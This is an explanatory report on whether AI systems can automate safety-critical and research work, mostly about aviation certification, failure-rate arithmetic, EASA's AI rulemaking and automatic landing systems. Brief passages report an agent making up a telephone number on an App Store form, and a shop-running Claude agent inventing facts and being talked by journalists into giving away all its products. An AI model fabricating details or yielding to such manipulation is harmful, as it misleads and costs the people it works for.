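# Can Current AI Systems Automate Safety-Critical and Research Work? The Evidence

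## What counts as automating safety-critical or research work?

Automation is the transfer of work from people to machines, and it is much older than artificial intelligence (AI). Looms, telephone exchanges and aircraft autopilots took over tasks that people had done by hand, and engineers decided in advance what each machine would do. General-purpose AI systems, which companies train on very large amounts of text and other data, can attempt a wider range of work. People now use them to write software, answer customers and analyse scientific data. There is disagreement about how much of this work the systems can do without a person.

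Safety-critical work and scientific research are useful test cases because they are hard for opposite reasons. A computer flying an airliner must almost never fail, because one failure can kill hundreds of people. In research most attempts fail anyway, and the hard part is finding something new and true.

Work is safety-critical if a failure in it can cause death, serious injury or comparable damage. *Safety Critical Systems* (Knight, 2002) shows that the category extends beyond cockpits and reactor control rooms. In 1996 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission warned reactor operators about two programs that engineers use to calculate whether a structure will hold. Users had reported 150 errors in them, and the Commission did not know how nuclear plants had relied on the programs in their safety analysis. Neither program controlled a reactor, but an error in either could have led to a flawed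 reactor structure. According to IEEE's reference page *Safety Critical*, developers of safety-critical systems must follow special rules and produce evidence of reliability before deployment. Certification is a regulator's finding, based on such evidence, that a system meets the safety requirements for a stated use.

### Learned components and agents

Conventional safety-critical software follows written requirements. An autopilot that holds a given altitude computes its commands from formulas that an engineer chose, and an inspector can trace the program back to its requirement. A learned component gets its behaviour from training on data. For example, developers train a program to find the runway in a camera image by feeding it many pictures. A training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers are correct, and no line of the resulting program describes what a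 runway looks like.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), in the second issue of its concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, lists the difficulties this creates for approval. The training data may not represent the conditions in service, the component may behave in unintended ways, and people can only partly understand how it works. Because of these difficulties, some companies that apply to EASA have gone back to AI techniques based on explicit rules.

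A large language model is also a learned component. It takes in text and puts out text, so on its own it can draft an email but cannot send one. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, describe how developers turn such a model into an AI agent by running it in a software loop. The model proposes a step, the software carries it out with a tool such as a web browser or a code interpreter, and the result goes back to the model, which then proposes the next step. Reid and colleagues call the part that runs the loop the harness and the part that supplies tools and memory the scaffold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 30 countries back, uses "scaffolding" for the tools and the code that connects them to the model. The simplest usage is to call everything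 around the model the scaffold.

A test of an agent therefore tests a model and a scaffold together, and the same model can do better or worse with a different scaffold. The scaffold also determines how much the agent does alone. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines agents as working with little or no human oversight. Reid and colleagues leave the amount of oversight open, which seems better because the scaffold can include checkpoints where the agent has to wait for a person's approval, and whoever deploys the agent can switch them on or off.

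### Automation and augmentation

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines automation as the use of technology to perform tasks with reduced or no human involvement, which is broad enough to include a spelling checker. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) separates automation from augmentation, the distinction that matters most in the rest of this report. A system automates a task when its output takes effect without a person checking or completing it. It augments a worker when that worker uses the output and stays responsible for checking it. A coding assistant augments a programmer who reads its suggestions before accepting them, while a customer-service chatbot that grants refunds by itself automates that task, even if both run on the same model.

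Real arrangements are often less clear-cut. EASA's classification has three levels: assistance to a human, human-AI teaming, and advanced automation. According to EASA's announcement of the concept paper, systems at the middle level take decisions automatically under human oversight. By the stricter definition, such a decision counts as automated if it takes effect before the supervisor can judge it, as is likely when the supervisor has only two seconds to object.

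Automating a task is also different from automating a job. A job consists of many tasks, some of them never written down, and an employer may still need a person after a machine has taken over most of them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026, judged that agents could complete a variety of software tasks with limited oversight but could not yet handle the range of tasks and long-term planning needed to fully automate many jobs.

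In a small experiment, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, had an agent build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. They kept the programming easy on purpose because many tests already cover it. They wanted to test the rest of the publishing process, which included signing the app, posting a privacy policy, filling in Apple's forms and getting through its review. The agent succeeded with one avoidable human intervention, after it lost track of where certain credentials were stored. It also made up a telephone number for the review form. This is still far from a developer's whole job, which also includes deciding what app is worth building and taking responsibility for it afterwards.

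### Capability and reliability

Capability is what a system can achieve on a task at least some of the time. Reliability is how consistently, robustly, predictably and safely it performs. Rabanser and colleagues took those four dimensions from engineering practice in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. A reliable system gives the same result when someone repeats the request, and keeps working when the request is reworded or a tool fails. Its stated confidence indicates when it is likely to be wrong, and its failures do limited harm.

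Suppose an AI assistant drafts 1,000 letters a month and gets 90% of them right. If a clerk reads every draft and catches 95 of the 100 bad ones, five bad letters go out, and the office still saves time if reading is quicker than writing. Without the clerk, all 100 go out and nobody knows which ones are bad. Rabanser and colleagues similarly conclude that an agent with a 90% success rate and unpredictable failures may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable working alone.

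However, the clerk is a weaker safeguard than this arithmetic suggests, because people tend to rely on automated systems without enough scrutiny. This is called automation bias, and a long run of good drafts encourages it.

The same error rate causes more failures when a task has more steps. If an agent gets each step right 90% of the time, and its errors are independent and never repaired, it completes a ten-step task about 35% of the time (0.9^10). Real agents repair some of their mistakes, so this example is not a forecast.

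The average also doesn't show how failures are distributed across tasks. Two systems may each succeed in 60% of attempts. If one always succeeds on the same 60% of tasks, its owner can learn which those are and assign it only those. The other may have a 60% chance of success on every task, which leaves its owner no set of tasks it can be relied on to complete.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that the distinction matters because current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks, where two models with equal scores can differ a good deal in how they fail. They grant that a system that never failed would be reliable by definition. Better models do not remove the further difficulty of specifying the conditions under which to measure reliability. Engineers classically define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. For an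 aircraft system, they can state the operational domain, meaning the places, weather, traffic and inputs for which the maker declares it fit. An agent on the open web may meet any page, tool or instruction, so nobody can say over which conditions to count its failures.

### How the two kinds of work differ

The table gives the typical case for each kind of work. Both columns have exceptions.

| | Safety-critical work | Scientific research |
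|---|---|---|
| Cost of one error | Possibly many deaths | Usually lost time and money; more if others build on a false result |
| Can one repeat the attempt? | In a simulator or test, yes; in service, often no | Usually, as often as the budget allows |
| How soon does an error show? | Often at once in operation; a design fault can lie hidden for years | In seconds if a program can test the result; otherwise perhaps in months or years |
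| Who can check the result? | Engineers and regulators before use; an operator with little time during use | A program for some tasks, specialists for the rest |
| Who must give permission? | A regulator, in aviation and similar fields | Often nobody for work on a computer; review boards for some experiments |

Safety-critical work requires very few failures in mostly familiar situations. A landing system that succeeded 99 times in 100 would fail about six times a day at an airport with 600 daily landings. In research, a system that fails 99 times in 100 can still be useful. If it produces 100 attempted proofs and a proof-checking program rejects all but one, that one may justify the whole effort.

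A verifiable task is one whose result a program or a formal check can score without expert judgement, and Reid and colleagues explain why agents do best on such tasks. In software engineering, a program can test the output and errors surface quickly, which helps the user and gives developers a clear signal for training the model. Legal work is harder to check because a qualified practitioner has to assess the answer. Long-term planning is also harder because there is no correct plan to compare with, and an early error affects every later step.

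Much of science is more like law and planning than like software. In open-ended research, the investigator must also choose which hypotheses to test, what evidence would settle them, and when to change course. If 99 of 100 attempted papers were wrong, reading them would burden specialists, and any wrong paper they missed would cause further harm.

Engineers also can't always tell whether a safety-critical system has worked. Knight describes Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station where a computer system with more than 650 microprocessors was responsible for shutting the reactor down in an emergency. The system passed 48% of its test cases. Reports listed the other 52% as failures, but for many of those cases the testers could not determine whether the system had passed.

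### Four kinds of evidence

Claims about what AI systems can do rest on automatically scored benchmarks, expert-graded trials on real tasks, operating records, and companies' reports about themselves. These kinds of evidence have different weaknesses.

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks, usually scored automatically. It is easy to repeat and lets anyone compare two systems. Kapoor and colleagues argue that benchmark scores can overstate or understate a system's ability. Developers can train a model towards any task specified precisely enough to score, and test questions leak into training data, so scores may rise faster than the underlying skill. But an agent that could do the task may fail because of a CAPTCHA, the puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. Benchmarks can also contain errors. Rabanser and colleagues dropped 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, a simulation of customer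 service, after other researchers found errors in them. Finally, a solution can pass a benchmark without being good enough for real use. SWE-bench consists of real software repairs, and the people who maintain the software would reject many solutions that pass its automatic tests.

Expert-graded trials come closer to real work. An agent gets one or a few long tasks, and experts judge the result and read the log of what the agent did. The App Store experiment, one such trial, cost about $1,000, and another, in which an agent built a compiler (a program that translates source code into machine instructions), cost about $20,000, so nobody repeats these trials hundreds of times. A single success shows that something is possible but not how often it would happen. If people help when the agent gets stuck, it is hard to say how much of the result to credit to the agent. Kapoor and colleagues, who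 advocate these trials, also concede that often only the people who ran them write them up.

An evaluation designed for expert grading can also become a benchmark without many people noticing. OpenAI designed GDPval, a set of long professional tasks, for expert graders, but people often cite results from a version graded by a language model.

An operating record shows what happened when a system did real work with real consequences. For safety-critical systems it is the most convincing evidence, but it covers only the conditions the system has met. On 26 October 1992 the London ambulance service switched its whole area from manual to computer-aided dispatch in one step. The new system worked during the quiet early hours, but that record did not cover heavier demand. As demand rose during the day, the system became practically unusable, and Knight sees good reason to think the delays led to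 deaths or injuries.

Rare failures are also hard to measure. If a system runs for a million hours without a fatal failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about three per million hours, at 95% confidence. Aviation aims for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, and Knight says testing cannot verify that a system is this reliable. Safety records also mix the machine's performance with that of the people around it, since a flight that a pilot rescued is recorded as safe.

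AI developers' own reports are often the only source on how they use their systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that outsiders know little about the systems companies deploy internally, and that trade secrets justify some of this secrecy. But in its own reports, a company that sells the product also chooses what to measure, over what period, and what to compare it with.

Outside testers can find failures that a company's advertised results don't show, as they did in an experiment by the AI company Anthropic. From June 2025, its model Claude ran a small shop in the company's office, in partnership with the firm Andon Labs. Kapoor and colleagues write in the essay version of their paper that the first phase lost money through poor planning, invented facts and excessive discounts, and that Anthropic made these problems public. For the second phase, which used newer models,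 the company advertised a profit every week. But when it invited staff of the *Wall Street Journal* to try to break the system, they talked the agent into giving away all the products.

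## What must a system prove before it may fly an aircraft?

The maker of a new airliner must show, in a form that a regulator can check, that the design is safe enough before it carries passengers, so it cannot wait to collect an operating record first. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) describes an accepted way to do this for a large aeroplane's systems in advisory circular AC 25.1309-1B (2024). The European equivalent, EASA's AMC 25.1309, uses the same failure classes and probability limits.

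### From a hazard to a number

Engineers first list what the aircraft's systems do, such as braking the wheels, displaying the altitude or moving the elevator, and ask what would happen if each function stopped or went wrong without the crew noticing. They assign each failure condition to a severity class, which determines how often the condition may occur and how strictly developers must build any software that could cause it.

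| Severity class | Typical effect | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour | Software level |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | None on safety | No limit | E |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort for passengers | 1 in 1,000, as a guide only | D |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people, or a crew near its limits | 1 in 10 million | B |
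| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion | A |

The limit of one in a billion per flight hour comes from accident statistics. When regulators worked it out, airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of them. Regulators therefore allowed one such accident per ten million hours for all the systems together. They assumed that an aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could destroy it, and allotted a hundredth of that rate to each. The limit applies to a whole failure condition, such as the crew losing all pitch control, and not to a single pump, chip or program.

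To find out whether a design meets the limit, engineers draw a fault tree, which traces the condition back to the component failures that could cause it. They add the probabilities of failures that could each cause it alone and multiply the probabilities of failures that must happen together. Two independent pumps that each fail once in 100,000 hours will both fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours (10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰). Multiplying is valid only if nothing can disable both pumps at once, so the engineers also search for shared causes such as a common power supply, a fire or a mechanic's repeated mistake. In July 1989, debris from a broken engine on a United Airlines DC-10 cut the lines of all three hydraulic systems, and more than 100 people died in the crash landing at Sioux City. A separate rule forbids any design in which a single failure could be catastrophic, however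 improbable.

These requirements depend on choosing the right severity class. Boeing rated an unwanted activation of MCAS, a program on the 737 MAX that pushed the aircraft's nose down, as major in normal flight because it assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and counter it. The ban on single points of failure covers only catastrophic conditions, so under that rating it did not apply to MCAS, which took its readings from one sensor at a time. The assumption proved wrong in two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people.

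### Software gets a level instead of a probability

Engineers can measure how often pumps wear out by running many of them, but software does not wear out. If a program contains a mistake, every copy contains it and will fail when given the inputs that trigger it, so a second computer running the same program does not protect against the failure.

For this reason regulators judge software mainly by how its developers made and checked it. The accepted standard is DO-178C (2011), from the American standards body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE. Each software level in the standard stands for a list of objectives that the developers must meet. Level A has 71, and for 30 of them someone other than the person who did the work must check it. A level does not stand for a failure rate, so engineers may not write "Level A" into a fault tree as if it meant one in a billion.

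Most of the objectives help build a chain of evidence that an inspector can follow in both directions. System requirements lead to software requirements, then to a design, then to lines of source code, and every requirement also leads to tests. If a line of code has no requirement behind it, the developers must explain or remove it, even if it seems harmless, because nobody has analysed what it might do.

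Testers write tests from the requirements, then measure how much of the program those tests exercised. At Level C, the tests must run every statement. At Level B, they must also make every decision come out both true and false. At Level A, they must also achieve modified condition/decision coverage, which means showing that each condition in a decision can change the decision's outcome by itself.

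Suppose a program should raise the spoilers, the wing panels that help an aircraft stop, if the wheels are on the ground *and* the throttles are at idle. Two tests would satisfy Level B, one with both conditions true and one with both false. But a program with "or" mistakenly typed instead of "and" would pass both. Level A tests must include the two cases where only one condition is true, either of which would expose the mistake. With ten conditions, Level A requires at least 11 tests, while testing every combination would take 1,024.

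This process is good at finding code that departs from its requirements, but much weaker at finding requirements that are wrong. In September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in a crosswind on a wet runway, and one main wheel leg touched down about nine seconds before the other. The software held back reverse thrust until both legs carried weight, as designed. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway, and two people died.

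### Three billion hours

A sceptic might prefer to measure the failure rate directly. Suppose that failures arrive at random at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability of getting through T hours without one is then e^(−λT). To claim with 95% confidence that λ is below one in a billion, a tester needs a run so long that a system exactly at the limit would survive it only 5% of the time:

e^(−λT) = 0.05, so T = −ln(0.05)/λ ≈ 3.0/10⁻⁹ = 3 billion hours.

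A thousand aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year log three million hours a year, so they would need 1,000 years without a failure to demonstrate the limit for catastrophic failures. One failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours. Correcting the fault would create a new program, so strictly the count would restart from zero. The same fleet could demonstrate the limit for hazardous failures in ten years and the limit for major ones in about five weeks, so the difficulty is specific to the catastrophic limit.

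In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA explain why it is impractical to show by testing that software fails no more than once in a billion hours. Even with 10,000 computers running copies day and night, the test would take 34 years. They also considered reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the falling rate at which debugging turns up new errors. Such a model may fit the debugging data well, but extrapolating to one failure in a billion hours covers several orders of magnitude for which nobody has data.

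Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) by asking what a rational observer should believe after a successful test. If the observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate and sees the program run for t₀ hours without a failure, the probability that it will survive a further t hours is t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has an even chance of surviving another 1,000 and about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving another billion. An observer who was already nearly certain that the program was perfect would reach a higher figure, but most of that confidence would come from the prior belief.

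One serious reply to this argument is that redundancy lets engineers claim a tiny failure probability for the whole system from modest ones for its parts, as with the two pumps. If two different programs do the same job and each fails once in 100,000 hours, a fleet can test each in weeks, and the product of the two rates is a tenth of the limit. But if one failure in 100 is common to both programs, they fail together once in ten million hours, which is 100 times too often. To stay within the limit, they must share fewer than one failure in 10,000. Showing that by observation would take about 30,000 failures with none shared, which at one failure per 100,000 hours is again three billion hours.

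Independently written programs do fail on the same inputs. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two universities write 27 versions of the same program. In a million tests, versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had argued in 1985 that this can happen because some inputs are harder than others for everybody. Suppose two independently written programs each have a separate 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on the hardest 1% of inputs, and never fail on the rest. Each program then fails on one input in 100,000, and both fail on one in 100 million. That is 100 times the rate expected if their failures were independent across all inputs.

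Simulation removes the shortage of flight hours, because a large computer centre can run many simulated flights faster than real time. But it can't test situations that nobody thought to include, and rare failures often begin there. A formal mathematical proof that a program meets its specification covers every input, and a supplement to DO-178C allows such proofs to replace some tests. But the proof doesn't show that the specification is right, so proving that the Warsaw software met its specification would not have prevented the overrun.

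Each of these methods justifies more confidence, but none provides a measured failure rate of one in a billion. Regulators accept conventional software at Level A partly because aircraft with software made this way have flown for decades with few disasters that investigators could trace to a coding error. That record is weak evidence for the safety of software made in a different way.

### Why learned components fit badly

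The neural network from the previous section, which finds the runway in a camera image, breaks the chain of evidence near its start. Nobody can write a complete requirement for what a runway looks like at dusk, in rain, with tyre marks over the paint, so the training images take the place of that requirement. Developers would use a network for this task because the requirement is so hard to write.

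Code coverage also loses most of its meaning for a neural network. The program that runs the network mainly multiplies and adds numbers and has few branches, so a handful of test images can exercise nearly every line. The same lines run whether the network's answer is right or wrong. An independent reviewer who reads the code learns little about what the network will do.

Developers can measure how often the network is wrong. By the same arithmetic as before, three million correct answers in a row would support a claim of less than one error per million images. A camera that takes ten images a second produces 36,000 an hour, so a network at that limit would make an error about every 28 hours. A system that ignores isolated readings can tolerate one bad image, but successive images are nearly identical, so a network that misreads one is likely to misread the next fifty. For the claim to hold,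 the test images must also fairly represent what the camera will see in service, which is hard to establish for weather that occurs once in ten years. Adding a second network may not help much, because the same images, such as those of low sun on a wet runway, are hard for both.

Formal proof has worked for some small networks. In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz and colleagues studied 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for drones, each with five inputs such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft. They proved, for instance, that one network always advised a strong right turn if the other aircraft was near and approaching from the left. They could state this precisely because "near" and "from the left" can be defined as ranges of numbers. There is no equivalent statement to prove for a network that looks for a runway in camera images, because "contains a runway" has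 no such definition in terms of pixels.

Designers can also have a conventional program, called a monitor, check the network's output and overrule it. For example, the monitor might compare the network's estimate of the runway position from camera images with satellite navigation and a stored map, and reject the estimate if they disagree. This seems the most promising route to using networks in critical functions, because the strict assurance then applies to a program simple enough to meet it. But it works only if the monitor has an independent way to recognise a bad estimate. This monitor could not check the estimate if satellite navigation failed, which is when the crew would most want the camera.

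### What EASA proposes

So far regulators have handled learned components one project at a time. When existing rules don't fit a novel design, they write a special condition, which is a set of extra requirements for that design. EASA already uses its first two concept papers on AI in this way. *UK Special Condition Trustworthiness of Machine Learning Based Systems*, from Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, is based on the finding that the current specifications for small aeroplanes do not adequately cover such systems.

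EASA took the first step towards general rules on 10 November 2025, when it published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. EASA describes the proposal as a response to the requirements for high-risk systems in the European Union's AI Act. According to Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework*, the group that helped to develop the proposal included the FAA, Boeing, Thales and Amazon. The proposed requirements are not yet tied to any particular kind of aircraft or operation.

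How much a developer must prove depends on the possible harm, as with conventional systems, and on how much authority the AI has. EASA's full scale also has a Level 0, below the three levels described earlier, for systems that process information with no link to a decision. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, splits each of the three higher levels in two. At Level 1A the system helps a person in general, and at 1B it helps with decisions. At 2A the person and the system cooperate, and at 2B they collaborate. At 3A the system decides but a person can override it, and at 3B nobody can override it.

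NPA 2025-07 covers Levels 1 and 2. Only the third issue of EASA's concept paper, released as a proposal in June 2026, covers Level 3. EASA (2026) says this issue opens the way to operations where the human user is remote or absent. It also adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit rules. The second issue, on which EASA based its rulemaking, covers only machine learning, including deep learning. It classes large language models as hybrid AI and leaves them for later guidance.

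For the runway camera, the applicant would first have to declare an operational domain, such as daylight approaches to paved runways with a stated minimum visibility. It would then need to show that the training, validation and test images represent that domain, that the three sets are independent of each other, and that it can trace the data to its source. EASA calls the wider discipline learning assurance. It is meant to do for training what DO-178C does for programming, by showing that the developers have found and corrected errors in the data and the learning process, and that the model works on inputs that were not in its training data.

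The proposal relies on evidence of a careful process because the direct measurement is not feasible, as with conventional software. But learning assurance does not yet have decades of safe flying to support it. EASA seems to accept this, since it told Halldale it would at first limit how critical an AI system's function may be. It also does not allow a system to keep learning in service. Developers may retrain a model on the ground, but must introduce the new version through a controlled and documented change.

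The objectives are more settled than the methods for meeting them. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, 2026) notes that no regulatory guidelines yet specify which tools and methods developers should use. It is particularly difficult to translate the operational domain of the whole system into the narrower conditions that the network must handle, and then into the design of the network, with a traceable link at each step. The familiar problem of missing requirements recurs here. For example, if the operational domain includes daylight, somebody must decide which combinations of glare, haze and shadow the data must contain.

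In EASA's scheme, explainability serves engineers and accident investigators, who need to reconstruct why a system behaved as it did, and pilots, who need to know in the seconds available what the system is recommending and whether it is outside its limits. In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) warns that putting a person "in the loop" is not enough. The applicant must give that person a workable role, with training, alerts and a means of overriding the system and recovering from its errors. Good design can reduce the automation bias described earlier, but not eliminate it.

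The same reasoning applies to AI tools used on the ground. If engineers fully and independently verify a tool's output, EASA might not require them to qualify the tool. If they rely on the output without such checks, they must qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. A language model could therefore draft flight software today without being approved itself, provided that the draft then went through every step of DO-178C. That checking would limit what the developers saved.

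NPA 2025-07 has little effect until a second proposal connects it to existing rules, and that proposal is late. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the mandate for the whole task, lists 17 sets of rules to amend, from initial airworthiness to ground handling. EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026) scheduled the second proposal for the first quarter of 2026, another for remaining areas such as aerodromes for the fourth quarter, and the final decision on the general requirements for 2027. Comments on the first proposal closed in March. In September, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* described the second proposal as still to come and reported that EASA had not yet published its responses to the comments on the first. The second proposal was also missing from the list of recent work that EASA presented to the Asian and Pacific authorities that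 month.

Mitchell told Halldale that EASA expects to approve no systems at Level 2 or 3A before 2035, and none at Level 3B before 2050. If his account is right, a learned system is unlikely to be approved for sole command of an airliner soon.

### The FAA and the pilots

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) is a plan of work, not a proposed rule. The agency intends to keep its existing approval process, start with uses where failure would do little harm, and rely on technical standards that industry and regulators write together. It distinguishes learned AI, whose behaviour is fixed before approval, from learning AI, which changes in service and needs a different kind of assurance. The FAA also wants developers to treat AI as a tool and avoid describing it as a person, so that responsibility stays with the people who design and use it. EASA's phrase "human-AI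 teaming" fits poorly with that advice. In practice the two agencies take similar approaches, since both begin with fixed models in limited roles.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots' associations across Europe, thinks EASA is already conceding too much. It told Halldale that people must remain the "sole decision-making authority", and that regulators should not grant AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical settings. It considers systems unsuitable if nobody can understand or trace their decisions. It also wants AI to meet the same standards as any other aircraft system, and control over how manufacturers use the data that pilots generate.

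The association represents people whose jobs are at stake, but its argument about standards is sound. A certificate for a learned component would mean less than one for conventional software if regulators granted it on weaker evidence. The association's demand for sole human authority is harder to defend as a general principle, because conventional automation already acts without a pilot's approval, for example when an airliner's flight computers block a command that would stall the aircraft. But pilots can reasonably object to giving the same authority to a component whose behaviour nobody can trace to a requirement. Level 2 would permit that under human oversight, so the dispute is about whether a pilot could notice and correct a wrong decision in time. EASA had also planned rules for "smart cockpits" with more advanced automation, but it lists that task as on hold.

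## How much of flying is automated, and why are pilots still there?

On a routine airline flight, the pilots usually switch on the autopilot within minutes of take-off and leave it on until shortly before landing. But holding a course is only one of a pilot's functions, and some are much more automated than others.

| Function | Automated in airline service | Left to the pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Autopilot and automatic throttle for most of the flight; automatic landing on suitably equipped runways | Taxiing, almost all take-offs, most landings |
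| Navigation | A computer follows the programmed route and calculates fuel and arrival time | Entering and checking the route, changing it for weather or traffic |
| Communication | Text messages replace some radio calls | Understanding instructions, reading them back, questioning doubtful ones |
| Monitoring | Warnings of terrain, other aircraft, stalls and system faults | Judging whether a warning is true, noticing what no sensor measures |
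| Decisions in abnormal situations | Checklists on a screen; on a few types, automatic emergency descent or collision avoidance | Diagnosing the fault, deciding what to do and where to land |

Almost everything in the middle column is conventional software. For an automatic landing, two radio beams from the ground mark the runway's centreline and the descent path. The autopilot measures how far the aircraft is from each beam and steers to reduce that distance. An instrument that measures height above the ground triggers the final raising of the nose. Several autopilot channels run side by side, so a fault in one does not spoil the landing. A British Trident airliner made the first automatic touchdown with airline passengers aboard in June 1965. Sixty years of success with such conventional systems is weak evidence about learned ones.

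In a project that ended in June 2020, Airbus had an A350 take off and land automatically using cameras and machine-learned image recognition instead of radio beams. The project made more than 500 flights. About 450 only collected video, and six, with five take-offs and landings each, tested the automatic function. The system has not entered airline service.

### An autopilot for emergencies

Garmin's Autoland is the most complete automatic flight system that regulators have approved for small aircraft. It takes over if a passenger presses a button or the pilot stops touching the controls for too long. According to AVweb's *Epic E1000 AX Autoland Earns FAA Certification*, the system compares airports by runway length, distance, terrain, weather and remaining fuel. It then flies to the one it selects, broadcasts its intentions by radio, lands, brakes to a stop and shuts down the engine.

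The FAA first certified Autoland in May 2020, on a single-engine Piper. AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft* reports that by October 2026 more than 2,500 aircraft had the system and four more models had gained approval that year. Two of these, the HondaJet Elite II and the Embraer Phenom 300EV, were the first twin-engine jets to have it. Garmin expects to add three Cessna Citation jets and the Beechcraft Denali in 2027.

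Autoland was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025. A Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers was climbing through 23,000 feet after leaving Aspen, Colorado, when it suddenly lost cabin pressure. The pilots put on oxygen masks, and Autoland engaged by itself. They could have taken back control but left the system on and watched it, according to the operator's statement in AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025). They were in cloud over mountains, ice was forming on the aircraft, and they did not know why the cabin had lost pressure. Autoland flew the aircraft to an airport near Denver and landed it safely.

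The aircraft's automatic radio message reported "pilot incapacitation", although both pilots were conscious. The tower controller, who could not reach them by radio, cleared the aircraft to land on any runway and kept other traffic away. The system succeeded in this one attempt, but two pilots were ready to step in, and the controller had to work around its inability to take instructions.

The system also doesn't need to be as reliable as an airline autopilot, because it is meant for flights that would probably end in a crash without it. If, hypothetically, one automatic landing in ten failed, it would still save nine out of ten aircraft in emergencies, but no airline could use it for ordinary landings.

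### Learned systems on test flights

Merlin, a company in Boston, is trying to automate communication as well as control. CNN's *AI is learning to fly airplanes and aviation is starting to embrace* describes a reporter's flight in May 2026 in the company's Cessna Caravan, a single-engine propeller aircraft. The system, Merlin Pilot, handled the controls from take-off to touchdown and landed in a slight crosswind. A language-processing model interpreted spoken instructions from a mock air traffic controller and answered in a computerised voice. The test pilot kept his hands off the controls, but the aircraft turned to a new course only after he said "Authorize", so the turn counts as augmentation.

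Understanding controllers' spoken instructions is a sensible first task for a learned component. Controllers already expect pilots to repeat each instruction, because people mishear them too. A misunderstanding therefore has a fair chance of being caught before the aircraft acts on it, whereas an error in the last seconds before touchdown leaves no time for such a check.

In August, Merlin (2026) announced that New Zealand's aviation authority had completed the third stage of its software review for the flight control computer and the communication system, which checks whether tests have verified the software against its requirements. The company and the authority had also agreed on what evidence would show that the learned language component is safe. Merlin must still produce that evidence, and the system has no certificate. Later that month, the authority made Merlin an approved design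 organisation. This approval, which lets the company's own engineers sign off certain design changes (Merlin, 2026), is a judgement about the organisation, not the autopilot.

Merlin says it has flown hundreds of test flights. Even if it had flown 500 without a serious failure, the true failure rate could be as high as one in 167 flights, at 95% confidence. Most of the company's near-term plans are military. It has a contract with a ceiling of more than $100 million to develop its system for the C-130J transport. *Merlin To Test Autonomous Caravan for Military Casualty Evacuations* (Ryan, 2026) reports a planned $500,000 demonstration of uncrewed medical evacuation in Morocco. A pilotless military version of Textron's SkyCourier cargo aircraft is still a concept.

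Civil cargo projects have gone a little further, though mostly with someone aboard. AIN's *The year in eVTOLs* (2026) describes three that flew in an FAA trial programme for aircraft not yet certified. Joby flew an autonomous Caravan across the United States with an operator monitoring from the ground and a safety pilot aboard. The company says the safety pilot made no control inputs on the eastbound crossing. Reliable Robotics flew another Caravan at Albuquerque with a remote pilot in California and a safety pilot in the cockpit. Only Elroy Air's Chaparral, a hybrid-electric freighter, flew with nobody aboard, on demonstration flights in Louisiana in late August.

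General-purpose language models have barely reached this stage. In 2024 Justas Andriuškevičius and Junzi Sun tested agents built on several of that year's models as air traffic controllers in a simulator. The agents could look up aircraft positions, issue commands and consult a library of lessons from earlier runs. The best configuration resolved all but one of 120 imminent conflicts, each involving up to four aircraft. Newer models might well do better, but even resolving all 120 simulated conflicts could not show that an agent fails as rarely as aviation demands. The test also included little of what controllers deal with every day, such as misheard calls and pilots who do something unexpected.

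### The ironies of automation

Nearly all these projects rely on a person to take over if the machine fails. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why that person may struggle to do so. Her examples came mainly from industrial plants, but her argument also applies to cockpits.

Designers regard human operators as unreliable, so they automate the parts of a job that they can. The operator is left with the rest, which tends to be the hardest part, and must also watch the machine and take over when it fails. Bainbridge saw three problems with this arrangement. When almost nothing happens, people can watch closely for only about half an hour, according to research she cited. Operators who rarely control a process by hand get worse at it. They also lose track of its current state, which they need to know to make decisions. Workers in manually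 controlled plants would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but a pilot whose autopilot disconnects may have only seconds.

She concluded that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in operator training, because its operators get the least practice. This contradicts the usual business case for automation, which is that a better machine needs a less skilled operator.

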